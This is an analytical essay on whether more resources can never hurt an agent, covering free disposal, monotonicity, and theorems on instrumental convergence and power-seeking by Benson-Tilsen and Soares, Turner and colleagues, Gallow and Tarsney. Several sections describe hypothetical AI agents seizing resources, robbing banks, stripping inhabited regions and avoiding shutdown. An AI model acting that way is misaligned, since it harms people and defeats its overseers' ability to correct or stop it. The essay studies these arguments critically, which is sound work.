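# When More Resources Never Hurt: Free Disposal, Monotonicity and Agreement Among Subagents

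## What it means to say that more resources never hurt

In economics, free disposal is the ability to get rid of any amount of a resource at no cost and with no harmful by-product. Economists often assume it because it makes it easy to defend the useful claim that having more of something can never leave anyone worse off than having less. Several writers on artificial intelligence also rely on this claim when they argue that an agent with almost any goal would try to gather money, energy, matter or computing power. The claim is true under certain conditions but can fail otherwise.

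Bergstrom's (2018) entry *Free Disposal* in the *New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics* begins with a scene from Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, in which Alice wants to buy an egg from a Sheep who keeps a shop. One egg costs fivepence farthing (5¼ pence) and two cost twopence, but a customer who buys two must eat them both. Alice buys one, in case they are not nice. The second egg's implied price is 2 − 5¼ = −3¼ pence, so the Sheep is offering to pay her to take it. If Alice could throw the second egg away, she could tell, without knowing how good the eggs are, that she should buy two, eat one and keep the change. Because she must eat both, she has to weigh 3¼ pence against an egg that may be bad. Bergstrom is interested in when a good can have a negative price in a competitive market, which free disposal rules out.

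A *resource* is anything an agent can hold and use towards many different goals, such as money, energy, matter, computing power or information. The agent may be a person, a firm, an animal or a computer program. An agent's *feasible set* contains all the plans or outcomes it can bring about with the resources it holds. A *menu* is a set of options from which the agent will later choose one. *Monotonicity* means that having more resources, or a larger menu, is always at least as good as having fewer resources or a smaller menu.

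### The inclusion proof

F(r) is the feasible set of an agent that holds resources r, and F(r′) is its feasible set when it holds more, r′. The agent's utility function u gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. V(r) is the highest utility the agent can reach in F(r).

Now suppose that F(r) lies inside F(r′), so the agent can still do everything with more resources that it could do with less. Let x be the best outcome in the smaller set. Since x is also in the larger set, the best outcome there is worth at least u(x), so V(r′) ≥ V(r).

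The argument doesn't depend on what u rewards, so its conclusion seems to hold for every goal, whether an agent wants to cure a disease or count grains of sand. It comes close to showing that having more resources is *weakly dominant*, meaning at least as good as the alternative for every goal an agent might have and better for some. The proof supplies the "at least as good" part. For the "better for some" part, suppose F(r′) contains an outcome y that F(r) lacks. An agent that values y at 1 and everything else at 0 gains from having more, though agents with many other goals may gain nothing.

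The same proof appears in consumer theory. Levin and Milgrom (2004), in *Consumer Theory*, define a consumer's budget set as all the bundles of goods that cost no more than her wealth. If prices rise, the new budget set lies inside the old one, so the best she can do is no better than before. If her wealth rises, the new set contains the old one, so the best she can do is no worse. To show that extra wealth makes her strictly better off, Levin and Milgrom also assume local non-satiation, which means that arbitrarily close to any bundle there is another she prefers. The weaker claim that extra wealth does her no harm doesn't require this assumption.

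The words "no more than" in that definition matter because they allow the consumer to leave money unspent. Suppose instead that she had to spend exactly what she had, a requirement of the same kind as the Sheep's rule. Then a person with $100 and a person with $120 who faced the same prices would have no affordable bundle in common. Neither set would lie inside the other, so the proof would not apply.

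The proof also does not apply when two positions each offer something the other lacks, such as owning a boat and owning a tractor. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, measures how good a position is for an agent by the best prospect available from it, much as V does here. He proves that no measure of power that most goals favour can rank every pair of options an agent might face, so comparing some pairs requires knowing what the agent wants.

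### Four conditions behind the proof

The proof is valid, so any doubt has to be about whether its premises fit the agent and the world. It takes the following for granted:

1. The agent can discard the surplus, or leave it idle, for nothing.
2. Holding the surplus changes nothing else.
3. Considering options, or screening them out, is free.
4. The agent picks the best option, and the options it passes over do not affect it.

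Formal models tend to build these conditions into their definitions, where they are easy to miss. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, argue that resources "can only lead to more freedom of action" and so are never detrimental. In their model, an agent divides its resources among the regions of a universe, and whatever it does not use carries over intact to the next step. Each region changes only in response to what the agent does there, so unused resources have no effect on anything. The agent takes the best feasible strategy without any effort to find it. These simplifications are normal for a first model, but each can fail in ordinary life.

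To start with disposal, suppose a woman with $500 in the bank and an empty driveway inherits a car that no longer runs, and a scrapyard will charge her $100 to tow it. Before the inheritance, she could have an empty driveway and $500. Now she can have the car and $500, or an empty driveway and $400. Her old position is not in her new feasible set, so F(r) is not contained in F(r′), and she is worse off if she has no use for the car. Leaving the car where it is helps only if the space is free. If she has to rent a parking place, the car has *upkeep*, which is the cost of keeping a resource, whether or not the owner uses it.

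A *side effect of holding* is a change in the world, or in how others act, caused by possessing a resource and not by using it. Supplemental Security Income, a US benefit for older and disabled people with little money, is an example. A single person's countable resources must not be worth more than $2,000, according to the Social Security Administration's *Spotlight on Transfers of Resources* (2026), and the full benefit for one person is $994 a month, according to the federal *2026 SSI and Spousal Impoverishment Standards*. So a recipient with $1,900 in savings who receives another $500 and keeps it can lose far more than $500. Giving the money to a relative may also make the recipient ineligible, for up to 36 months. A well-informed recipient may avoid the loss by spending the money at full value on things the programme does not count. The proof, however, treats leaving the money idle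 as the safe choice, and here that choice causes the loss.

Other people can react to what someone has, even when no official rule is involved. The philosopher Gallow points out in *Instrumental Divergence* that having a larger menu of options than everyone else may provoke resentment and competition. He also thinks it is rational to prefer a curated list to a longer one, because a longer list takes more deliberation.

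That second point concerns *attention cost*, the time, effort or computation spent on considering options or screening them out. In *Preferences and Indifference Curves*, an open textbook chapter, Bruneau and Mahoney imagine an American who speaks no Hindi trying to order from a menu entirely in Hindi. Their point is that people need to know something about goods before they can rank them, but the example also illustrates attention cost if she has a phone that translates one dish a minute. She can find her favorite among eight dishes within eight minutes, but if it is one of eighty, she may search for over an hour, or give up and order something worse. The long menu contains every dish on the short one, so the inclusion holds, yet she can do worse with it because the proof compares only the best dish on each menu and does not account for the search. She would gladly skip the other seventy-two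 dishes, but she cannot tell which they are until she has translated them.

The last condition is maximisation, meaning that the agent chooses what it thinks best from the options available. In his Nobel lecture, *From Cashews to Nudges*, Thaler (2017) describes a dinner party he gave for fellow graduate students in economics. In the text that Chicago Booth published, he puts out a large bowl of cashew nuts, the guests quickly eat half of it, and he moves the rest to the pantry. Everyone thanks him, then they wonder why, since each of them could have stopped eating at any moment. Removing the bowl only took an option away. Maximisation had failed, because with the nuts in reach the guests did not trust themselves to choose what they thought best.

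Thaler and Hersh Shefrin model such a person as an organisation with two members, a long-sighted planner and a doer who cares only about present pleasure. The planner can restrain the doer by making it feel guilty, but guilt takes away some of the pleasure of each nut. So the nuts left in the bowl can affect a guest who does not eat them, and the second half of the condition fails too. The planner and the doer are *subagents*, parts of a larger agent that have their own goals and a say in what the whole does. "The best option" for such an agent has no clear meaning without a rule for combining its subagents' goals or votes. One such rule is that the agent makes a change only if no subagent expects to be worse off.

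### Having a resource and getting it

The inequality V(r′) ≥ V(r) compares having more resources with having fewer, but leaves out what it takes to get more. Gallow writes that being a billionaire might well help him pursue his ends, but that he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money and might fail anyway. His second example is a superintelligent agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Already having a warehouse full of resources need not hurt this agent, but stopping to fill one would make the milk late.

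An agent that starts with r should therefore acquire more only if doing so leaves it better off, after accounting for the money, time and risk involved. Benson-Tilsen and Soares address this with the idea of a "cheap lunch", a plan that relies on some resources but has no permanent costs. Their example is building solar panels, which takes a lot of energy that the panels later replace. Acquiring resources through such a plan is almost as good as already having them, but with other plans the difference can be as large as Gallow's difference between being rich and becoming rich.

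The claim that more resources never hurt is about having resources, so a high price of acquisition is no evidence against it. Even where the claim is true, it doesn't show that an agent will try to acquire more. Upkeep, however, does count against the value of having a resource. Someone who receives a horse as a gift pays nothing to get it but must still feed it, so the cost of feeding it lowers V(r′) itself.

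### Liking more and being able to throw it away

Economists derive monotonicity in two ways, and often use the same name for both. One is to make an assumption about tastes. The University of Wisconsin lecture notes *Properties of Preferences* call preferences monotone if more of every good makes a person strictly better off, and strongly monotone if more of any one good is enough to do so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Preferences* use plain "monotone" for the stronger property, so it is worth checking which definition a source uses. Either way, this is a claim about what the person likes, and it may be false. A Macmillan microeconomics textbook gives the example of the 1,437th jelly bean, which might make the eater sick.

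The other way to argue that more resources never hurt is through free disposal. Someone with a 1,437th jelly bean doesn't have to eat it and can save it, trade it or give it away, which is why the textbook treats such cases as being of little concern. Bruneau and Mahoney note that strict monotonicity means that more is better, while free disposal supports only the weaker claim that more is not worse.

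The literature on auctions treats free disposal and monotonicity as almost the same condition. *The Cost of Simple Bidding in Combinatorial Auctions* (2020), which studies sales where people bid for packages of goods, uses "free disposal" to mean that a larger package is worth at least as much to a bidder as any package it contains. *Effectiveness of Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Auctions* explains that this holds because a bidder can at worst dispose of the extra items for free.

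Yang (2012), in *Free disposal, monotonicity and equilibrium*, distinguishes free disposal from monotonicity. He starts from a utility function u that need not be monotone, then lets the agent discard things at no cost. The agent then values any bundle at the value of its best part, since it can keep that part and throw away the rest. In symbols, û(A) is the maximum of u(B) over all bundles B contained in A. Yang calls û the monotonic cover of u. One agent in his examples has the following values for three objects, a, b and c.

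| Bundle | Value if the agent must keep everything | Value with free disposal | What the agent keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 5 | 5 | a |
| b | 0 | 0 | nothing of value |
| c | 1 | 1 | c |
| a and b | 0 | 5 | a |
| a and c | 0 | 5 | a |
| b and c | 0 | 1 | c |
| a, b and c | 6 | 6 | everything |

In the second column, adding b to a destroys all of a's value, while in the third, adding an object never lowers the value. The agent has the same tastes in both columns, but it can throw things away only in the third. Free disposal also neutralises objects that are harmful on their own. In another of Yang's examples, an agent values an object at −6, but the object's value under the monotonic cover is 0.

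This matters when nobody knows what the agent wants. An argument meant to cover almost any goal cannot assume that the agent likes having more, because that is an assumption about its goal. Free disposal is mostly an assumption about the world. Suppose an agent wants only to own nothing, and someone hands it a gold bar. If it can drop the bar without losing anything, the gift has not made it worse off.

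Free disposal does not help an agent that wants never to have owned gold, because dropping a gold bar does not undo having owned it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares avoid this problem by valuing a history only by its final state, so an agent in their model cannot have such a wish. If outcomes include the whole history, F(r) no longer lies inside F(r′), however easy disposal is. The proof works for any u, but it requires first deciding what counts as the same outcome, and that decision limits what the agent can care about.

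## The view that extra resources can never harm a rational agent

Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain drives, including one to acquire resources. A drive here is a tendency that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts it. Computation and physical action both take space, time, matter and free energy (energy available to do work), so "almost any goal can be better accomplished by having more of these resources" (quoted in Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*).

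Omohundro's standard example is a chess robot that values only winning as many games as possible against good players. He explains in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) that the robot could use more computing power to run its algorithms and more money for chess books and tutors. It would want these resources early, so that it could use them for longer and keep others from getting them first. It might break into computers or rob banks, since nothing in its utility function counts against doing so.

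Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, turned this into the *instrumental convergence thesis*, which holds that some intermediate goals would help with so many final goals, in so many situations, that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He counts acquiring resources among these goals for two reasons. With mature technology, an agent could turn matter and energy into almost anything it wanted, including computers, backup systems and defences. Acquiring more would also take very little effort, because self-copying spacecraft could settle much of the observable universe once the agent had built and launched the first one.

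Even an agent with a modest goal could have a use for more resources. Bostrom argues that a superintelligence that cares only about what happens on its home planet could use distant matter to defend the planet, or to build computers that work out better uses for the planet's resources. A superintelligence that wants exactly 32 paperclips can't be quite certain, after making them, that it counted correctly and that every clip meets the specification. If the chance of a mistake is 1% and each round of checking halves it, the first round raises the probability of success by half a percentage point, the second by a quarter, and so on. The gains shrink but never reach zero, so an agent that maximises expected utility (the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities) would keep checking, and keep gathering what it needs to check, as long as it had nothing better to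 do.

Impatience may do little to stop an agent from seeking distant resources. An agent may discount the future so steeply that resources it could reach in 100 million years are worth almost nothing to it today. But it would also send the probe to fetch them far in the future, so it discounts the resources spent on the probe by the same factor.

According to Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, an agent will want every joule of energy if, for any plan it could follow, there is a better plan that uses one joule more. Agents that maximise paperclips, diamonds or the number of flourishing people all seem to meet this condition. An agent with a modest task and a penalty for its impact on the world may not. But if possessing a spare joule doesn't count as impact, the joule may be useless to that agent rather than harmful, in which case the weaker claim that more is never worse still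 holds.

Bostrom states the weaker claim explicitly for information. In formal models, the value of information is the expected value of an agent's best decision with it minus the expected value of its best decision without it. This difference is never negative, because an agent that learns something can still do whatever it would have done otherwise. Tarsney connects this reasoning with a theorem that I. J. Good published in 1966. Bostrom warns that the models rely on idealised assumptions that often fail, such as the assumptions that the agent does not value knowledge for its own sake and that other agents can't see into its mind. He also allows that agents without cheap technology, or with rivals of similar power, may not find it worthwhile to acquire more matter and energy.

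*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) contains a careful version of the inclusion proof for resources in general. The proof requires that the environment, the objective and the history stay fixed, and that every old plan keeps its value and remains available with no added penalty.

### A universe divided into regions

Benson-Tilsen and Soares set out to test Omohundro's argument mathematically, and they provide a model for checking their claim that resources are "never detrimental". The model's universe has n regions, and the agent acts in all of them at each time step. When region i is in state sᵢ and the agent takes action aᵢ there, a transition rule Tᵢ determines the region's next state, Tᵢ(aᵢ, sᵢ).

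At each step, the agent divides some or all of its resources among the regions, without sending the same resource to two places. The actions it can take in a region depend on the resources it sends there. For example, if it sends a drill and some fuel to a region, it may be able to take the action "dig" there. One action, called HALT, is available in every region even if the agent sends nothing.

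A second rule, the resource transition, determines what comes back. After a step of digging, the fuel may be gone, but the agent may get back the drill and some ore. What it holds at the next step is

(resources it left unallocated) ∪ (resources that come back from the regions),

where ∪ means that the agent holds everything in either group. Technology fits this scheme, since a machine can be a resource that an action needs and returns. So does space travel: the agent's actions in a distant region have no effect until it has obtained and spent what the journey requires.

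A strategy is a list of actions and allocations that ends with HALT in every region, and it is feasible if the agent has the resources for each step when it reaches that step. The agent's utility is the sum of a separate score for each region's final state, U = U₁(s₁) + … + Uₙ(sₙ). The agent follows a feasible strategy with the highest utility.

An agent is *indifferent* to a region if it gives every state of that region the same score. An agent that wants only to build telescopes on Mars would be indifferent to Earth. Benson-Tilsen and Soares ask whether such an agent would leave Earth alone.

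### Cheap lunches and the three theorems

An action is *null* if it yields no resources beyond those the agent put in. An action *preserves* resources if the agent gets back at least what it put in. A *cheap lunch* is a plan for one region in which every action preserves resources and at least one action is not null. An example is sending a drill to a region for one step and getting back the drill and a barrel of oil. A *free lunch* is a cheap lunch that needs no resources.

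This definition of a cheap lunch is so strict that the paper's own example of solar panels doesn't quite qualify, since the panels return the energy spent on them only at later steps. The strictness simplifies the proofs because the agent never has to wait for a cheap lunch to return the resources it used.

A cheap lunch is *compatible* with a strategy for the other regions if, at every step, it needs only resources that the strategy leaves unused. Lemma 1 shows that if a feasible strategy takes only null actions in region i, replacing those actions with a compatible cheap lunch gives another feasible strategy. If the agent is indifferent to region i, the two strategies are equally good.

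The proof is by induction. The agent starts with the same resources under both strategies. Suppose that at some step it holds at least as much under the new strategy as under the old one. It can then send the same resources to the other regions as before, supply the cheap lunch from what remains, and leave any extra unallocated. The lunch returns everything, so the agent again holds at least as much at the next step. The other regions therefore go through the same states as before. Region i may end up in a different state, but the agent doesn't care about that. This argument applies the inclusion proof at every step.

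Theorem 1 follows at once. If an optimal strategy has a compatible cheap lunch in a region to which the agent is indifferent, then some optimal strategy includes a non-null action there. The theorem shows only that acting there can be optimal, since leaving the region alone might be just as good. A free lunch is compatible with every strategy, so the result then holds whatever the agent wants in the other regions.

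Theorem 2 gives conditions under which the agent *must* take a non-null action. Let u be the highest score the agent can get outside region i without any resources from region i. Suppose the agent could score more than u with certain extra resources, and a compatible cheap lunch in region i would supply them in time. If the agent is indifferent to region i, every optimal strategy includes at least one non-null action there.

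To prove this, Benson-Tilsen and Soares compare two strategies. Strategy d takes the cheap lunch and uses the proceeds, so outside region i it scores more than u, the best score there among plans that ignore the region. Strategy e is any strategy with only null actions in region i. It gains no new resources there but might still send some of its existing resources to the region, so they need to show that it scores at most u outside region i. They do this by "simply leaving unallocated" whatever e would have sent. The rest of e can go ahead unchanged, so its score outside region i is at most u. Region i adds the same amount to both totals, so d has the higher total score.

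This step requires idle resources to do no harm. Suppose the agent owns drums of toxic waste, and e sends them to region i, where an action destroys them. That action is null because it returns nothing new. If the agent ignores region i, it has to keep the drums. In the model, they stay in the unallocated pool and have no effect, so the agent does as well elsewhere as it did under e. If the drums leaked or needed a guard, the agent might do worse. Strategy e could then score more than u outside region i, and the proof would no longer show that d is better.

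Theorem 3 extends the result to agents that care somewhat about region i. Let Δ be the difference between the highest and lowest scores that states of the region can have. If the extra resources would raise the agent's score elsewhere to more than u + Δ, every optimal strategy still includes a non-null action in region i. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call this a partial confirmation of Omohundro's thesis. They also write that rational agents will tend to seize all available resources, but the theorem guarantees only at least one non-null action in the region. An agent would seize everything only if each further unit were worth taking.

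### The Bit Universe

Their example of such a world is the Bit Universe. Each region is a row of m cells, and each cell contains 0, 1 or X, where X stands for disorder. At each step, the agent can burn one 0 or 1 in each region, which permanently turns it into X and yields one unit of energy. It can also spend a unit of energy to change a 0 into a 1 or the reverse. Its score is the number of 1s in each region at the end, multiplied by a weight for that region.

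One example has two regions with three cells each. Region g contains 000 and has weight 1. Region h contains 101 and has weight 0, so the agent is indifferent to it. The agent starts with no energy.

| Bits burned in h | A best final state of g | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | X10 | 1 |
| 1 | X11 | 2 |
| 2 | 110 | 2 |
| 3 | 111 | 3 |

If the agent leaves h alone, it must burn one 0 in g for the energy to flip another, and it ends with a single 1. With three units of energy from h, it can flip all three 0s. The second unit adds nothing without the third, but it does no harm, since the agent could leave it unspent.

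Burning a bit takes no resources and yields energy, so it is a free lunch. Here u is 1, and the agent can score 3 with energy from h, so Theorem 2 applies. Benson-Tilsen and Soares show that if the regions other than h start with at least m zeros, every optimal strategy burns all, or all but one, of the bits in h.

Now suppose the agent gives h a weight of w. The score from h can vary by at most 3w, so Theorem 3 guarantees a non-null action in h when 3 > 1 + 3w, or when w is below ⅔. At w = 0.25, the agent still burns all of h and scores 3. At w = 0.6, it does better by burning only the 0 in h and one of the 0s in g, which gives it enough energy to flip the other two bits in g. It scores 2 from g and 1.2 from h, for a total of 3.2. Both weights satisfy the theorem, but the difference matters greatly to an inhabitant of h who wants to keep the 1s, because the agent burns them at w = 0.25 and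 leaves them alone at w = 0.6.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares ask what would happen if people lived in region h. The agent would either burn the bits there or set them to 1, and people would probably want neither. It might trade with them, but only while trade brought in more than force. Plentiful resources elsewhere would not protect them, because the agent could take those as well. Anyone who expects the agent to leave Earth alone would have to argue that stripping the planet uses more resources than it yields. Benson-Tilsen and Soares find this implausible, since a square metre of land receives on the order of 10 million joules of sunlight a day and on average holds another 100 million joules in energy-rich biomass. *New paper*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of the work, includes the same proviso, that the resources must be useful enough to outweigh what it takes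 to extract them.

### Where the conditions enter the model

Free disposal comes from the rule that unallocated resources carry over unchanged. Every agent can therefore store unlimited resources without loss or upkeep. HALT lets the agent do nothing in any region without using resources, so it never has to draw on what it has stored. The model does not assume that sending more resources to a region allows more actions there. Sending a bulldozer might leave the agent with fewer actions than sending nothing, but the agent can keep the bulldozer in storage.

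In the model, holding resources has no side effects, because the rule Tᵢ depends only on a region's state and the action the agent takes there. A country in region i can respond to soldiers the agent sends, but not to weapons the agent keeps in the warehouse. The agent also doesn't value its holdings in themselves. Its utility function has a term for each region's state but none for what the agent has, so resources left over at the end don't change the total.

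Because the agent acts everywhere at once, it can gather resources in one region without slowing its work in another, which Gallow's milk-delivery agent can't do. This makes resources easier to get but doesn't reduce any harm from having them.

The agent would need attention when choosing a strategy, but its search requires none, however many strategies the extra resources make feasible. The strategies it rejects cannot tempt it or make the one it follows worse.

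Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, gives a reason to expect real systems to come closer to this ideal. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could travel in circles forever, using up time and energy without getting anywhere better. Competitors can exploit such a pattern. A system able to modify itself would therefore have an incentive to remove it, along with weaknesses that nobody has exploited yet, if the repair didn't take too many resources. This supports the assumption that the agent chooses consistently, but the search still takes resources. Omohundro also allows that some faults may remain because fixing them would take more resources than keeping them.

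### The limits that Benson-Tilsen and Soares state

Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that no realistic agent can maximise expected utility, since it would have to be more or less omniscient. Practical algorithms have to use approximations, and the model cannot show which strategies a particular algorithm will find. They still think the model is informative about very capable systems, because if an ideal maximiser would find some way to strip a region of its resources, a sufficiently powerful approximation that could work out how would very likely do the same.

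Another limit is that the agent is outside the universe it acts on, which makes it awkward to study self-preservation or improvements in intelligence. One can imitate death by adding a state of the world after which the agent's actions have no effect, and imitate faster computers by letting the agent act only once every hundred steps until it acquires certain resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call these devices somewhat ad hoc. The separation also helps to explain why planning uses no resources, since an agent outside the universe uses none of the universe's energy to think.

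Other agents are the hardest thing to fit into the model. It can include them only if the main agent has some general way to predict what its actions will do in a region, whether or not anyone lives there. Benson-Tilsen and Soares want a clearer account of what happens when similarly powerful agents compete for resources. Bostrom expressed a similar reservation about superintelligences that might have powerful rivals.

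These points affect how widely the theorems apply without making them wrong. A commenter on *Walkthrough of ‘Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals’*, a plain-language guide to the paper, objects to the statement that the paper proves instrumental convergence. The commenter writes that one can instead build toy models in which it happens, then ask how much the result depends on the models' details and how relevant the models are to reality. The commenter expects convergence across a wide class of toy models. That seems right for models with a free warehouse, since Lemma 1 depends on little else about the regions.

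### From every goal to most goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) later studied what *most* goals favour in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They use Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves between states and the chance of reaching each next state depends only on the agent's current state and action. A reward function gives each state a number, and an optimal policy is a rule for acting that collects as much reward as possible, usually with later rewards counting less.

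Suppose an agent can go left and stay in state A permanently, or go right and choose either B or C to stay in permanently. There are six ways to assign the rewards 1, 2 and 3 to the three states. Going right is best in the four that put the 3 at B or C, and going left is best in the two that put it at A.

The inclusion proof doesn't apply to these branches, because A isn't available on the right. Turner and colleagues use a weaker condition, which requires only that the right branch contain a *copy* of the left one, with the same structure but different states. They then count the ways of rearranging each reward function's numbers among the states. An action tends to be optimal, in their sense, if at least as many rearrangements favour it as favour the alternative. This method can compare sets of options when neither contains the other, but having more options is then worse for some goals.

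Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as roughly the best value an agent can get from it, averaged over many reward functions and leaving out the reward for the starting state itself. If rewards are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state can expect ½ per step, while one that can choose between two states and stay in the better one can expect ⅔ per step in the long run. They prove that, under certain symmetries, actions that keep more options open tend to lead to more power and tend to be optimal.

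Another of their theorems is that agents that maximise average reward over unlimited time tend to avoid any single final state when many alternatives are available. Being shut down is often such a state. In Pac-Man, most reward functions make staying alive better than running into a ghost, even though most of them are nothing like the game's normal scoring.

Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that most agents that give distant rewards almost as much weight as near ones will stockpile resources. Their results cover optimal policies in finite environments, and they describe one environment in which seeking power is a detour for most reward functions. They also note that designers do not pick reward functions at random, so counting all the rearrangements of a reward function may not reflect the goals that real systems have. Thorstad (2026) writes in *Instrumental convergence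 and power-seeking* that most other power-seeking theorems build on this model, and that the exception is earlier work by Benson-Tilsen and Soares.

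## The view that this is true only when costs are assumed away

Benson-Tilsen and Soares assume that their agent can store resources at no cost. Gallow argues that the claim that power is valuable to almost any agent is trivially true if "power" is defined to leave out costs, and doubtful if the definition includes them.

### Cost-free power and birthday candles

If power is defined as the ability to pursue one's ends effectively without incurring costs, then more power is always worth having, but only because the definition excludes anything that could make it a burden. Gallow points out that cost-free birthday candles are valuable in the same sense, and so is a cost-free ability to dance the Macarena. Having a free candle is weakly dominant, but only agents with a use for candles gain from it, so this kind of value doesn't imply that superintelligent machines will pursue candles or dancing.

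This definition also makes power depend on an agent's goals, since something costly for one agent may be free for another. An observer who doesn't know those goals therefore can't tell what would make the agent powerful, or whether its power would come at anyone else's expense.

Other writers define power as having more options. Gallow finds it less clear that power in this sense is always valuable, because having more options can bring deliberation and resentment.

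The candle example is a strong objection to putting "cost-free" into a definition. It is a weaker objection to the inclusion proof, which requires costs to be absent but doesn't exclude them by definition. Whether keeping a resource costs anything depends on the resource, and may differ between money in a bank and a horse in a stable.

### Having, pursuing and what counts as a cost

Gallow uses his billionaire example to distinguish the value of having something from the rationality of pursuing it. He thinks people often blur the two when they say that an AI system "will be incentivised" to gain resources. This could mean that the system would benefit from having them, or that trying to get them would be its best option. The first claim is easier to defend, but we need the second to predict what the system will do.

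*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* tests the second claim by comparing two plans that start with different actions and then follow the same rule. Observing that successful plans often pass through a certain state isn't enough, since something else may explain the association. For example, successful firms may have large offices because they could afford them after they succeeded.

Some people have suggested to Gallow that a superintelligent agent would face much lower costs in acquiring resources than people do, so it would be more willing to acquire them. He replies that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who assumes the agent's costs are low is assuming something about its desires, which the argument was supposed to leave open.

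This reply is stronger for some costs than for others. Suppose an agent wants only paperclips and must use up wire to build a machine that makes more wire. The cost is the paperclips it could have made from the wire it used. A more skilful agent wastes less wire and so gives up fewer paperclips, and an agent that wanted wire fences would benefit in the same way. But if the agent also hates the noise of machines, getting better at saving wire won't make it mind the noise less. Greater intelligence can reduce the time and material an agent needs, which helps any agent with another use for them, but it doesn't follow that acquiring resources has a low cost for every goal.

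### Tarsney's sets of lotteries

Tarsney replies by defining power without mentioning costs or the agent's own ends. He uses *lottery* to mean a list of possible final outcomes with a probability for each. When an agent faces a series of choices and chance events, each strategy it can follow gives it a lottery. A position's set of lotteries contains all the lotteries the agent can get from there by choosing a strategy.

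One position gives more power than another by *inclusion* if its set contains every lottery in the other's set and at least one more. It gives more power by *interiority* if the other's set lies inside its own without touching the boundary.

For example, suppose a council is about to turn a field into an orchard, a pond or a car park. A resident with a small campaign budget can raise the probability of any one outcome to 50%, leaving 25% for each of the others. She can also choose her campaign at random, which gives her mixtures of these three lotteries. Now consider two ways of enlarging her set:

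- A friend who grows fruit trees offers to help, but only with a campaign for the orchard. She can now also get a 60% chance of an orchard, with 20% for each of the others.
- She gets a larger budget and can raise any one outcome to 60%, leaving 20% for each of the others.

With the friend, her new set contains the old one, but only the larger budget places the old set in the interior of the new one. The table shows the highest probability she can achieve of getting what she wants.

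| What the resident wants | Small budget | Small budget and friend | Large budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| An orchard | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| A pond | 50% | 50% | 60% |
| Anything but a car park | 75% | 80% | 80% |
| Anything but an orchard | 75% | 75% | 80% |
| No preference | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Tarsney's Proposition 1 concerns cases where one set of lotteries contains another. By the inclusion proof, the larger set is never worse. To show that it is strictly better for some goals, we can represent each lottery as a point in a triangle whose corners are the three outcomes. The smaller set is a convex region because the resident can mix any two lotteries in it, so a straight line can separate it from a new lottery outside it. In the example, the lotteries that give the orchard a 55% chance form such a line.

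Expected utility is a weighted average, so the lotteries that an agent values equally also lie on straight lines. For some goal, these lines run parallel to the dividing line and expected utility rises towards the new lottery. An agent with that goal prefers the new lottery to everything in the smaller set. In this example, the goal is to get an orchard.

A slight change to the goal doesn't reverse this preference, so agents with a whole range of goals must benefit from the larger set. Tarsney uses this to predict the choices of a *random agent*, an expected utility maximiser whose goal is drawn from a probability distribution. The distribution treats all outcomes alike, rules out no range of goals and gives zero probability to having no preferences. Such an agent picks the larger set if it gains from it and chooses at random if it doesn't, so overall it is more than 50% likely to pick the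 larger set.

Proposition 2 states that if the smaller set lies in the interior of the larger one, the larger set is strictly better for every goal except a uniform one, which values all outcomes equally. The agent's favourite lottery in the smaller set lies strictly inside the larger set, so the agent can shift a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more. For example, a resident who wants a pond could do no better with the smaller budget than a 25% chance of an orchard, 50% of a pond and 25% of a car park. With the larger budget, she can move one percentage point from the car park to the pond. A random agent therefore chooses the larger set with probability 1.

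### What an agent will pay for a larger set

The two propositions have different implications when getting the larger set requires money or risk. A resident who wants only a pond gains nothing from the friend's help, so she won't pay anything or take any risk for it. The larger budget raises her chance of a pond from 50% to 60%, so she will take some risk to get it.

Suppose she can try to raise the money, but failure would make the car park certain. If p is the probability of failure, her chance of a pond is 0.6 × (1 − p), which is better than 0.5 if p is below one in six. A resident who only wants to avoid a car park has less to gain, so would accept a risk of only up to one in sixteen.

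Tarsney's first answer to the charge of triviality is that an agent that strictly gains from a larger set will bear some cost or risk to reach it. His results therefore go part of the way toward showing what an agent would pursue, not only what it would accept as a gift.

However, Proposition 2 doesn't show that there is some minimum burden every agent will accept to get more resources. Someone who barely cares what happens to the field and hates public meetings might not attend even one to get the larger budget. She would benefit from having it, but not enough to justify going.

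### Free information and Good's theorem

Tarsney's second answer is that inclusion and interiority cover several things, including survival, that other writers consider useful for almost any goal. A destroyed agent has only one lottery left, and Tarsney supposes, with some idealisation, that a surviving agent could get the same lottery by doing nothing. On that assumption, an agent has at least as much power if it survives as if it is destroyed.

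Tarsney uses lotteries to explain Good's theorem that free information never has negative value for an expected utility maximiser. An agent that declines to learn something must choose among n actions straight away. An agent that learns it reaches a chance event first and then chooses among the same n actions. The second agent can still get any of the original lotteries by taking the same action whatever it learns, because each action's lottery, averaged over what the agent might learn, is the same as before.

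Suppose a farmer who wants to maximise her expected income must plant either rice or wheat, and the season is equally likely to be wet or dry. Rice earns $10,000 in a wet season and nothing in a dry one, while wheat earns $6,000 in either. Without a forecast she plants wheat, because rice would earn only $5,000 on average. With a free, accurate forecast, she can plant rice in wet seasons and wheat in dry ones, for an average of $8,000. If the free forecast is no better than a coin toss, she can ignore it and still earn $6,000. She would pay up to $2,000 for the accurate forecast, but paying anything for the useless one would leave her worse off.

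Gallow describes a case in which an agent would pay to avoid free information. The agent wants only paperclips and will later decide whether to hand one over. An infallible predictor has already given the agent 100 paperclips if it predicted that the agent would hand one over, and nothing otherwise. The agent can learn the prediction for free or pay 90 paperclips to stay ignorant.

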